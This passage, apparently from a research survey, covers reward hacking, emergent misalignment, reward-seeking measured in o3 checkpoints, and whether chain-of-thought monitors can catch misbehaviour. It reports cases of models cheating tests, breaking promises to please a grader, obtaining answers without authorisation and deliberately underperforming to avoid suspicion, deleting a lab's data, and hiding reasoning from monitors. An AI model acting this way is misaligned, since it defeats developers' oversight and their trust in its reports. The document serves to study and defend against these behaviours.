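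The controls also weaken the evidence that hacking itself causes the misbehaviour. When the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model in the same way but disabled the hacks, it still drifted slightly towards misbehaviour. For the 32-billion-parameter model and the largest GPT-OSS, misbehaviour rose after training on the documents alone, before any rewards. Anthropic had found no such rise. In the open models, then, part of the apparent effect of practising cheating may come from reading about it. A separate problem is that the prompt forbids the hacks, so rewarding a hack also rewards disobedience, which is a broader lesson than the hack itself.

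Developers often add a penalty during reinforcement learning to keep a model close to its original behaviour. With a high penalty, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model still hacked, but it misbehaved less elsewhere, and its chain of thought more often described solving the problem honestly. Golechha and colleagues suspect that a model that hacks without reasoning about it has mostly memorised the hack.

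### Emergent misalignment

Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. "Emergent" here means that a narrow lesson generalised in a way nobody intended, not that the behaviour appears above some threshold of scale.

The term "emergent misalignment" comes from a study that did not use reinforcement learning. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then sometimes gave malicious advice or wrote that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the wider misalignment disappeared. The code was the same in both versions, so the model's behavior depended on what writing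 it implied about the assistant.

It is unclear how the effect varies with model size. Among the models Betley's group tested, it was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. In the British experiments, the larger Olmo model misbehaved more when it learned of the hacks from a prompt, and the smaller one misbehaved more when it learned from documents. The largest GPT-OSS model hardly changed in the prompted runs, and it misbehaved less than before in runs that combined documents and a prompt. Larger models can draw more general conclusions from their training, but they may also start with firmer good habits, so there is no reason to expect a simple trend.

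Betley's classroom examples suggest a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable. The model may still learn the shortcut, but as something it does when permitted rather than against people's wishes. MacDiarmid and colleagues used this method at Anthropic. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI later reviewed the evidence and called the method a partial remedy that can still lead to bad generalisation.

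Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, explains that the prompt gives the model a harmless motive for the hack, following instructions, so the reward no longer has to strengthen a harmful one. Puria also notes that nobody can yet check in advance whether the model attributes its behaviour to the harmless motive. It might instead learn to pursue reward in any environment that resembles those with the prompt. Tests outside such environments would then show good behaviour and miss the problem.

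Penalising hacks is the more obvious remedy, but it has the drawback that only the hacks the monitor misses still earn full reward. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, let the model learn from the detected hacks but confined that learning to a separate set of parameters, which they removed after training. This could also remove hacks that the monitor had not detected, presumably because the model had stored similar behaviour in the same parameters. So far they have tried it only with small models and simple monitors.

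### Working for the grader

A model can exit early out of habit, without representing rewards at all. A reward-seeking model instead acts on its predictions about what the grader, the process that scores its output, will reward. It may write honest code if it predicts that the grader will catch shortcuts.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. They differ when the grader can be fooled, or when nothing is grading the model. A reward-seeking model might also pass alignment tests because it is trying to score well, just as it does on coding tests.

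Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes:

1. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about a world in which the grader and another party want opposite things. For example, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones.
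2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents. A second copy gets documents in which the two preferences are the other way round.
3. They give both copies the same tasks, which mention neither preference, and compare what the copies do.

An earlier version failed because it described only one party's preference. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. Giving two parties conflicting preferences prevents this. The researchers could have stated the preferences in the prompt instead, but models often recognise such a prompt as a test. One model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

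If $R_1$ is the rate of a behaviour in the copy that believes the grader wants it, and $R_2$ the rate in the copy that believes the grader wants the opposite, the measure of reward-seeking is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The logarithms keep the measure useful when a behaviour is already very common or very rare, since a rate of 97 percent can rise by only three percentage points. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

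They then applied it to copies of o3 that OpenAI had saved at successive stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later copies sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the gap changed little during the run. Training had therefore made o3 more sensitive to the grader in particular, rather than to preferences in general, although the strength of the trend varied across evaluations.

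Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model has promised its supervisor to be honest, but can complete its task only by breaking that promise. In the documents, OpenAI's leadership and the grader differ on whether honesty or task completion matters more.

| Copy of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
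|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Believing that the grader rewards completion multiplied the late copy's odds of breaking a promise by about 68, but only doubled the early copy's. This shows that the late copy's honesty depended on what it believed about the grader, and its choice of whether to keep a promise was often explicit in its chain of thought. It already broke promises at close to the higher rate before it read the documents, so they did not teach it to do so.

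OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as capabilities training went on, even in games. Believing that the grader wanted a behaviour changed how often GPT-OSS-120B did it by 33 percentage points on average. In a version that other developers had trained to cheat, the average change was 86 points. Cheating and reward-seeking are separate traits, but training one seems to strengthen the other.

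The result may not hold for every reasoning model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was a course project on one family of models, but it shows that training with verifiable rewards does not always produce measurable reward-seeking. The effect in o3 could be due to the length or variety of its training, or to something particular to its training environments.

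The o3 copies were also never products, and later safety training may have changed how they behave. But models that have had such training still show related behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. On one of its standard set-ups, METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which the model obtained the correct answers to a task without authorisation and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

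### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

The o3 results show that reward-seeking can grow during training, but not why. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for explaining why a trait becomes more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework attributes changes in a trait's rate, such as the rise in early exits from 1 to 17 percent of attempts, to measurable training pressures. Its developers have tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning.

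One such pressure may come from the variety of the tasks. Developers train reasoning models on many kinds of task so that their skills will generalise. *Physics of RL*, an essay that uses a simpler mathematical model, puts forward the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The essay sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that reason about the reward and those that do not. The average reward is then

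$$R = pS + (1-p)L$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that reason about the reward, $S$ is the average reward of those attempts, and $L$ is the average reward of the rest. The essay calls $S$ the reward-seeking skill and $L$ the local skill, because it consists of habits that work in one environment.

The equations for how $p$ changes resemble one that biologists use for natural selection, in which a trait spreads at a speed proportional to

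$$p(1-p)(S-L)$$

Suppose attempts that reason about the reward earn 0.6 on average and the others earn 0.4, so the skill gap, $S - L$, is 0.2. If only 1 percent of attempts reason about the reward, the expression equals about 0.002. At 50 percent it equals 0.05, so the trait spreads about 25 times as fast. A rare trait with an advantage therefore spreads slowly for a long time, and training may end before it speeds up.

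Two other quantities can change the outcome. Learnability is how quickly each skill improves with practice. If the local skill improves fast enough, it can close the gap before reward-seeking has spread. Transfer is how much practice in one environment changes behaviour in others, which is why the variety of environments matters. If a training run has 100 units of practice in a single environment, the local skill gets all 100. If the same practice is spread evenly over 50 environments, each local skill gets only two, if nothing carries over between them. Reasoning about what the grader will reward is useful in all 50, so it still gets 100 if it carries over fully.

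In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking came to dominate once training included enough different environments. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments this took, and the essay describes the relationship as roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. It warns against taking the details seriously. The simulations assume, for example, that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that getting better at a task does not help the attempts that reason about reward.

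A reader raised a more important doubt in reply to the essay, pointing out that arithmetic also transfers well between environments and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. Variety in training favours everything that generalises, including the reasoning skills that developers want. Whether it also favours reward-seeking depends on whether reward-seeking earns anything extra. If the checks are sound and the instructions are clear, a model gains little by thinking about the grader rather than simply doing the task. It gains most when it can pass the checks without doing the task, such as when an early exit counts as a pass.

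### Whether the starting point or the reward matters more

Reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that a model already has, though pass@k results show that it can sometimes create new ones. A similar question is whether rewards select among motives the model already has or build new ones. Developers should pay most attention to pretraining data and early training if rewards select among existing motives, and to reward design if they build new ones.

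There is evidence that the pattern of misalignment after narrow fine-tuning partly reflects what the model was like beforehand. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on test questions before any narrow fine-tuning. From these recordings alone, they could predict how aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules to see whether models could learn the same narrow task as well with less misalignment, but no schedule clearly did better.

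The research group Geodesic makes a theoretical case for the same view. Its *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which small differences before reinforcement learning grow during it. Different motives can also produce the same behaviour. If one attempt passes the tests because the model wants to help the user and another because it wants the reward, both get the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour either motive. The motive that was more common at the start then has the advantage. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* adds that training can only evaluate motives that appear in a model's attempts, so developers may be able to influence the result by changing which ones appear.

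But good initial behavior does little to protect a model from a flawed reward. In the early exit example, suppose that better pretraining data cut the initial rate of early exits from one attempt in 100 to one in 10,000. They would still make up 44 percent of attempts after three rounds, instead of 99 percent, and 94 percent after four. The better data would delay early exits from becoming dominant by less than two rounds. It would prevent this only if early exits became so rare that none occurred in the whole run. Correcting the checker so that early exits fail would remove their advantage.

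The model's starting point therefore matters most when a good and a bad tendency earn the same reward. If the bad tendency earns more, the reward matters more than the starting point. Whether reward-seeking earns more than honest work depends on the grader. If the grader is reliable, reward-seeking earns no more, so pretraining and early training, including training on the reasons for good behaviour, could decide whether it spreads. If the grader is flawed, reward-seeking earns more, and a long enough run would favour it even in a model that began with good motives. The o3 results fit the flawed-grader case, since grader-following rose during a single run, but they cannot confirm it, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often that run rewarded the wrong behaviour.

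## Whether the written reasoning shows why a model answered

When o3 broke a promise in order to satisfy its grader, it often wrote explicitly in its chain of thought that it was choosing to do so. A developer who reads the chain of thought can catch misbehaviour that isn't visible in the final answer, if the text includes the reasoning that led to the misbehaviour and the developer can recognise it.

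### Faithful, legible and monitorable text

A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer, and legible if a person can understand it. Monitorability is how well an observer, usually another model, can predict some property of a model's behaviour from the information available to the observer.

Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a note that a professor favours option C. The model chooses C because of the note, and a monitor must work out from the chain of thought whether the note changed the answer. In these invented cases, each of the three properties comes apart from the other two:

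| What the model writes | Legible | Faithful | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it is unsure and will trust the professor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clear argument for C that leaves out the professor | Yes | No | No |
| The true reason in French, when the monitor knows no French | Yes, to French speakers | Yes | No |
| The true reason in fragments that only another model can follow | No | Yes | Yes |
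| That it worked out C alone and the professor merely agrees, a remark it makes only when the note has swayed it | Yes | No | Yes |

The French case comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues. They use it to show that monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model. They also argue that developers usually don't need faithfulness if a monitor can identify the behaviour they care about.

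Real models show similar gaps. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three models judge another model's analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jurors saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. They correctly graded 42 percent of the analyses by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, while a jury that always answered "correct" would have scored 53 percent. In one case, all three jurors accepted the model's claim of an overflow, which could not happen because every function involved stops at the same character.

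One step in the model's written reasoning seems to have played some part in its verdict. When the researchers suppressed internal activity associated with that step, the verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random changes of the same kind. The jurors' failure therefore does not show that the reasoning was unfaithful.

In a second study, on hints from an authority, a monitor correctly separated the answers that a hint had changed from those it had not. But seven analyses of the model's internals found no compact mechanism behind the change, so it remained unknown whether the written reasoning was faithful. A rule based only on the final answer did just as well as the monitor, so the written reasoning may have added nothing.

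### Why hard misbehaviour might be visible

The best-known argument for reading models' reasoning comes from Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind:

1. The most serious harms a model could cause, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, probably require long planning.
2. A transformer cannot carry out a long enough series of dependent steps without writing some of them down, since only the text can carry a late result back to the first layer.
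3. Models learned to write from human text, so people can normally understand those steps.
4. Someone who monitors the chain of thought therefore has a good chance of noticing a model that is planning serious harm.

Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity of thinking out loud. They distinguish it from propensity, a model's habit of writing down reasoning it could have done internally. Propensity also helps monitors but is less dependable, because a model could lose the habit without losing any ability.

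Training gives another reason to hope that written reasoning shows why a model answered as it did. A model learns to make its answers look helpful and harmless because raters and reward models score them. But when the reward depends only on the final result, nothing directly penalizes the model for writing down a bad intention in its reasoning. Models that cheat on tests have written phrases such as "Let's hack" in theirs.

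The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a model that has to write out its work will also reveal its intentions. A model planning an attack on a network may have to write down which machines it has reached and which passwords it has tried, because it couldn't keep track of them otherwise, but it doesn't have to write down why it wants to get in. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the text for a hard task might contain only harmless-looking reasoning.

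Serious harm also might not require hard reasoning. The agent that deleted the only copy of a lab's measurements needed one short command. As people let models act on more important systems, the number of harmful acts this simple will grow.

The claim that people can understand the steps has held up fairly well so far. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that models' reasoning was generally interpretable and easy to monitor. But models learn to write readably in pretraining, and rewards for correct answers don't preserve this. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained on such rewards drifted away from readable English, and some recent reasoning models have used odd grammar or tokens.

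### Larger models and their written steps

If a model needs its written steps, changing a step should change the answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested this by cutting chains of thought short, rewording them and inserting mistakes. On many tasks, larger models' answers depended less on the written steps than smaller models' did, which suggested that monitoring would get harder as models grew.

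*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, October 2026) found the opposite. Xin gave 25 open models a smaller version of the room-swap puzzle, with four letters in four boxes. The models wrote the full arrangement after each swap. Xin then replaced one arrangement with a wrong one and let the model continue.

Suppose the boxes hold B, A, C, D and the edit changes this to D, A, C, B. The next instruction is to swap boxes 1 and 2. A model that relies on the text writes A, D, C, B. A model that has kept track internally can ignore the edit and write A, B, C, D. The table gives results for the Qwen3 models that had later training. Guessing would be right 4 percent of the time.

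| Parameters | Right without steps, two swaps | Right without steps, four or more swaps | Answer follows the edited step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9% | 4% | 18% |
| 1.7 billion | 23% | 5% | 85% |
| 4 billion | 46% | 5% | 91% |
| 8 billion | 45% | 5% | 94% |
| 14 billion | 58% | 4% | 100% |

The smallest model ignored most edits partly because it could not do the puzzle. Across all 25 models, the share of answers that followed the edit correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on the steps. But inability explains only part of the trend, because the smallest model still followed the edit just 44 percent of the time when Xin counted only problems on which the model's own steps had been right up to the edit.

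The two results are consistent if a model's reliance on its written steps depends on how hard the task is for that model. A large model that can add 17 and 25 in one pass will give the right sum whatever its written steps contain, so it appears to rely on them less than a small model does. No model in Xin's test could handle a list of 24 swaps without written steps, and the larger models used the steps more consistently. The column for two swaps shows that the point at which models need written steps is shifting. As models get better at short lists without writing, they may rely less on the text for those lists.

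Whether a model recovers from an edit to its reasoning also depends on the type of edit. Xin cites other work that found larger models recovered better from errors inserted into mathematical reasoning. An arithmetic mistake often conflicts with numbers still visible in the question, so a capable model can recalculate, but it would have to redo every earlier swap to recover from a false arrangement of boxes.

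Xin's puzzle supports the necessity argument less strongly than the results suggest. As with the room swaps, shortcuts that avoid writing exist for four objects, though probably not for five. The models therefore needed to write because they had not learned a shortcut, and a better-trained model might learn one. Xin also tested no model above 14 billion parameters and switched off Qwen3's longer reasoning mode.

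### Hints that models leave out

A model can easily leave a hint out of its written reasoning, because following a suggestion requires almost no calculation. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models questions with hints and found that the models often did not mention a hint that had changed their answer. Increasing model size does not seem to fix the problem. Xin cites a 2026 comparison of twelve open reasoning models in which model family and training method were better predictors than parameter count of how often a model acknowledged hints.

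This doesn't contradict Xin's own finding. The box puzzle tests whether the answer depends on what the model wrote, while a hint tests whether the model wrote down everything its answer depended on. A chain of thought can pass one test and fail the other, as Korbak's distinction between necessity and propensity predicts, because a model has to write down the boxes but can use a hint without mentioning it.

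The same distinction helps explain a mixed result from MonitorBench, a 2026 test that Xin also cites. More capable models tended to be less monitorable, but monitors did better when the decisive factor shaped the intermediate reasoning and not just the final choice. A harmful influence that, like a hint, changes only the final choice is therefore harder to catch than one that changes a long plan.

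### A score for monitorability

To compare models, Guan and colleagues needed a score that would not change merely because one model misbehaves more often than another. They multiply two rates:

$$\text{score} = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of runs with the behaviour that the monitor flags. The true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of other runs that it does not flag. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs, and the monitor flags 80 of those and 45 of the other 900. The score, TPR × TNR, is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25.

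The score does not account for how common the behaviour is, so a monitor with a high score can still flag mostly honest runs. Suppose both rates are 99 percent, which gives a score of 0.98, but the model cheats in only one of every 1,000 runs. In 100,000 runs, the monitor would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 999. A developer could still use those flags if checking them takes little effort, but blocking every flagged run would also stop the 999 honest ones.

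Nobody can read a model's true reasons off a label, so Guan and colleagues built three kinds of test:

- They add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell that it changed the answer.
- They set mathematical problems with only a few known routes to the solution and check whether the monitor can find the route the model took.
- They create situations in which the outcome reveals the behaviour, such as an impossible coding task that a model can pass only by cheating.

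In the tests with hints, the researchers also run the model without the hint but tell the monitor that the hint was in the prompt. The monitor therefore needs evidence that the hint made a difference, because it cannot succeed by noticing that a prompt contains no hint.

OpenAI's own account of its study, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and answers. Longer chains were generally easier to monitor. Most frontier models were fairly easy to monitor, but in one test of moral judgements, monitors were very bad at detecting when a model was flattering the user.

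OpenAI could also learn more from a finished run by asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint. Monitoring improved more when the monitor could read the model's reasoning about that question than when it saw only the reply. The models' reasoning was more candid than their replies to the user.

### What training does to written reasoning

Rewarding a model for correct answers can improve its chess without making its explanations match its moves. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) fine-tuned two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on chess and then used reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, one version learned to name the best move immediately, while the other learned to write a sequence of four to six good moves followed by the resulting change in the position's value.

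The two versions ended up playing about equally well, but only the one that had learned sequences, rather than single moves, wrote reasoning that matched the move it chose. This is probably because the single-move version could already choose well without reasoning, so it didn't need the text to pick a move. A developer who looked only at the final scores would have missed this difference.

Reasoning counts as "faithful" here if it agrees with the move, even if it doesn't reflect the model's internal calculation. A model could choose a move first and then write an argument to match.

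Reinforcement learning can also improve monitorability, even when nobody rewards it. OpenAI found that monitorability rose early in two of its large training runs and then changed little. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) used the same score to study this pattern in models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. The table shows how much the score rose on average for the two models.

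| Training data | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Following instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Everything except instructions | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The contrast between early and late gains comes partly from how the researchers measured them. They took the best point in the first 300 steps as the early result and compared later training with that peak, so chance variation makes the early gain look larger and the later one smaller. Still, the kind of data clearly mattered, since training on science lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's monitorability on code.

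Adding a final stage of instruction-following training raised the best score from 0.54 to 0.64 for the larger model and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the smaller one. These models also trained for 1,200 steps instead of 800, so some of the gain may come from the longer training.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains in monitorability mainly to more uniform responses and more attention to the prompt. Greater ability doesn't explain the gains, since monitorability fell in some subjects as the models solved more problems. The answers also didn't come to depend more on the reasoning. A monitor may find it easier to detect a hint when the model repeats more of the question. If so, training has made the text more monitorable without making it more faithful.

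### More thinking without writing

The necessity argument depends on how much a model can do in a single pass, and that amount is growing. Researchers measure it with a time horizon like METR's, but the model must answer immediately, without a chain of thought. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff found that this horizon had doubled roughly every year.

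GPT-6 Astra then moved well ahead of that trend. Forecasts based on data up to April 2026 had put the horizon at 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour because the model solved nearly all the available tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute separately estimated 30 minutes for mathematics. Astra improved most on tasks that need several steps in sequence, such as following a chain of lookups.

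Half an hour is short compared with the jobs that agents now do, so a model still has to write a lot to finish one. But the harmful part of a long job may be small. An engineer could decide to weaken a security check and think of an excuse in much less than half an hour. A model with a half-hour horizon might do the same internally while its written reasoning covers only the legitimate work.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) looked for the causes at each stage of development. It used two indirect measures of how hard a model is to monitor: single-pass ability and controllability, which is how well a model can shape its own chain of thought. A model that can control its reasoning could keep it looking harmless when it detects that it is being monitored.

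The stages affected the two measures differently:

- Better pretraining, measured by lower perplexity of the base model, raised single-pass ability.
- Some changes to the network's architecture raised it too.
- Reinforcement learning could raise controllability.
- Training on text written by other models could also raise controllability.

OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The finding about perplexity is the most troubling for alignment, because pretraining mainly aims to lower loss, and lower loss is one source of better reasoning. The same progress that makes models worth monitoring therefore also lets them do more reasoning without writing it down.

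As noted earlier, open models in 2025 mostly ignored instructions about how to reason. This low controllability looks like a defect if the aim is to make models follow instructions, but it is reassuring for anyone monitoring their reasoning, because a model that cannot keep its reasoning in French on request is unlikely to be good at disguising it. Even so, models can sometimes leave important things out of their reasoning, and further reinforcement learning may make them better at doing so.

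The 2026 study and OpenAI's finding a year earlier that reinforcement learning did not materially harm monitorability can both be correct, though they seem to conflict. The earlier study measured how well monitors did on the reasoning that models wrote, whereas controllability measures what a model is able to write, and a model can gain that ability without using it. The earlier frontier models also came from a period when OpenAI's pretraining loss had hardly changed, so results from them could not show the effect of a large fall in loss.

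*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a compilation by draganover (2026), reports a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and what the finished models can do without a chain of thought. The correlation is across successive models, so it cannot separate the effect of lower perplexity from that of other improvements made at the same time. Falling perplexity is still a useful warning that models may be able to do more without a chain of thought, and draganover asks every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has.

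The architectural changes weaken the argument more directly. Fortune (2026) reported that part of Astra uses recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, in which some layers run several times for each token. If 20 of a network's 60 layers run four times each, a token passes through 120 layers, so the model can do up to twice as many sequential steps before it has to write anything. The method also saves computing power, which gives developers a commercial reason to use it.

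Safety researchers objected that Astra reasons less in visible text. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that people on both sides of the dispute, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, had signed the 2025 paper arguing for monitoring. The 2025 paper asked developers to publish monitorability results with each model and to consider them when deciding whether to use a new architecture.

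By December the concern extended beyond one company. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are getting weaker in the unreleased models the institute tested.

Developers can offset some of this by choosing a smaller model that reasons for longer. OpenAI trained models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and found that such a model can be much easier to monitor than a larger one that reasons briefly, and nearly as capable. The company calls the extra computation and slightly lower ability a monitorability tax. It trained each size only once, and one model was well off the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

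### Rewarding informative reasoning

Developers could train the chain of thought to be informative instead of protecting it from training. The obvious method, rewarding a model when a monitor reads its reasoning correctly, has brought only small and inconsistent gains. Penalising whatever a monitor flags is worse, because a model may learn to avoid being flagged without changing its behaviour.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, use no monitor during training. They reward a chain of thought for making the model's own output easier to predict. For each prompt, the model produces $n$ chains of thought, each followed by an output. If $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the model gives output $i$ after chain $k$, then chain $i$ earns

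$$r_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + p_{i2} + \dots + p_{in})/n}$$

where $T_i$ is the output's length in tokens. Suppose one of four attempts cheats on a coding test. If its reasoning mentions the plan, the model might give the cheating program a probability of 0.9 after that text and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.3, so the fraction is 3 and its logarithm is 1.10. If all four chains are equally vague, each gives the program the same probability and the logarithm is zero.

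The method concentrates on the least informative chains, since a good average could hide a few that reveal nothing. It also limits how much the output that follows a given chain may change. Without that limit, the model could earn the reward by giving ordinary words private meanings that predict its output without informing a human reader.

Anwar and colleagues first tested whether this could repair reasoning that had become too short. They trained GPT-OSS-120B to use fewer tokens, which lowered its monitorability on a set of science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4. The score combines legibility with coverage, which is how fully the text contains the reasoning needed for the answer. The new training recovered 56 percent of the loss while keeping 80 percent of the token savings. It recovered only 24 percent on competition mathematics, which this training did not include.

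A harder test used a small Qwen model that had learned to leave its failures on coding tasks out of its reasoning. The new training raised the share of programs a monitor caught passing the visible tests without solving the problem from 1.4 to 37.4 percent, while false alarms rose from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. Longer reasoning did not explain the gain, because the monitor caught only 3.9 percent of such programs from a model rewarded for writing equally long chains.

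Without the limit on changed outputs, the monitor caught 54.5 percent but raised false alarms in 20.1 percent of the other cases. Guan's score would be higher for that version, at 0.44 against 0.36 for the limited version. Anwar and colleagues prefer the limited version because it keeps false alarms rare and solves more of the problems honestly. It is probably the better choice for a developer who has to review every alarm.

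The reward makes the text informative about what the model will do, but not necessarily about why. If a model writes that it will take a shortcut, that predicts the shortcut equally well whether the model is trying to please the grader or has only misunderstood the task. The training also strengthens a model's tendency to write down its reasoning, but it cannot restore the need to write it down. Korbak and colleagues warned that more advanced models might override such a tendency when they know they are being monitored.
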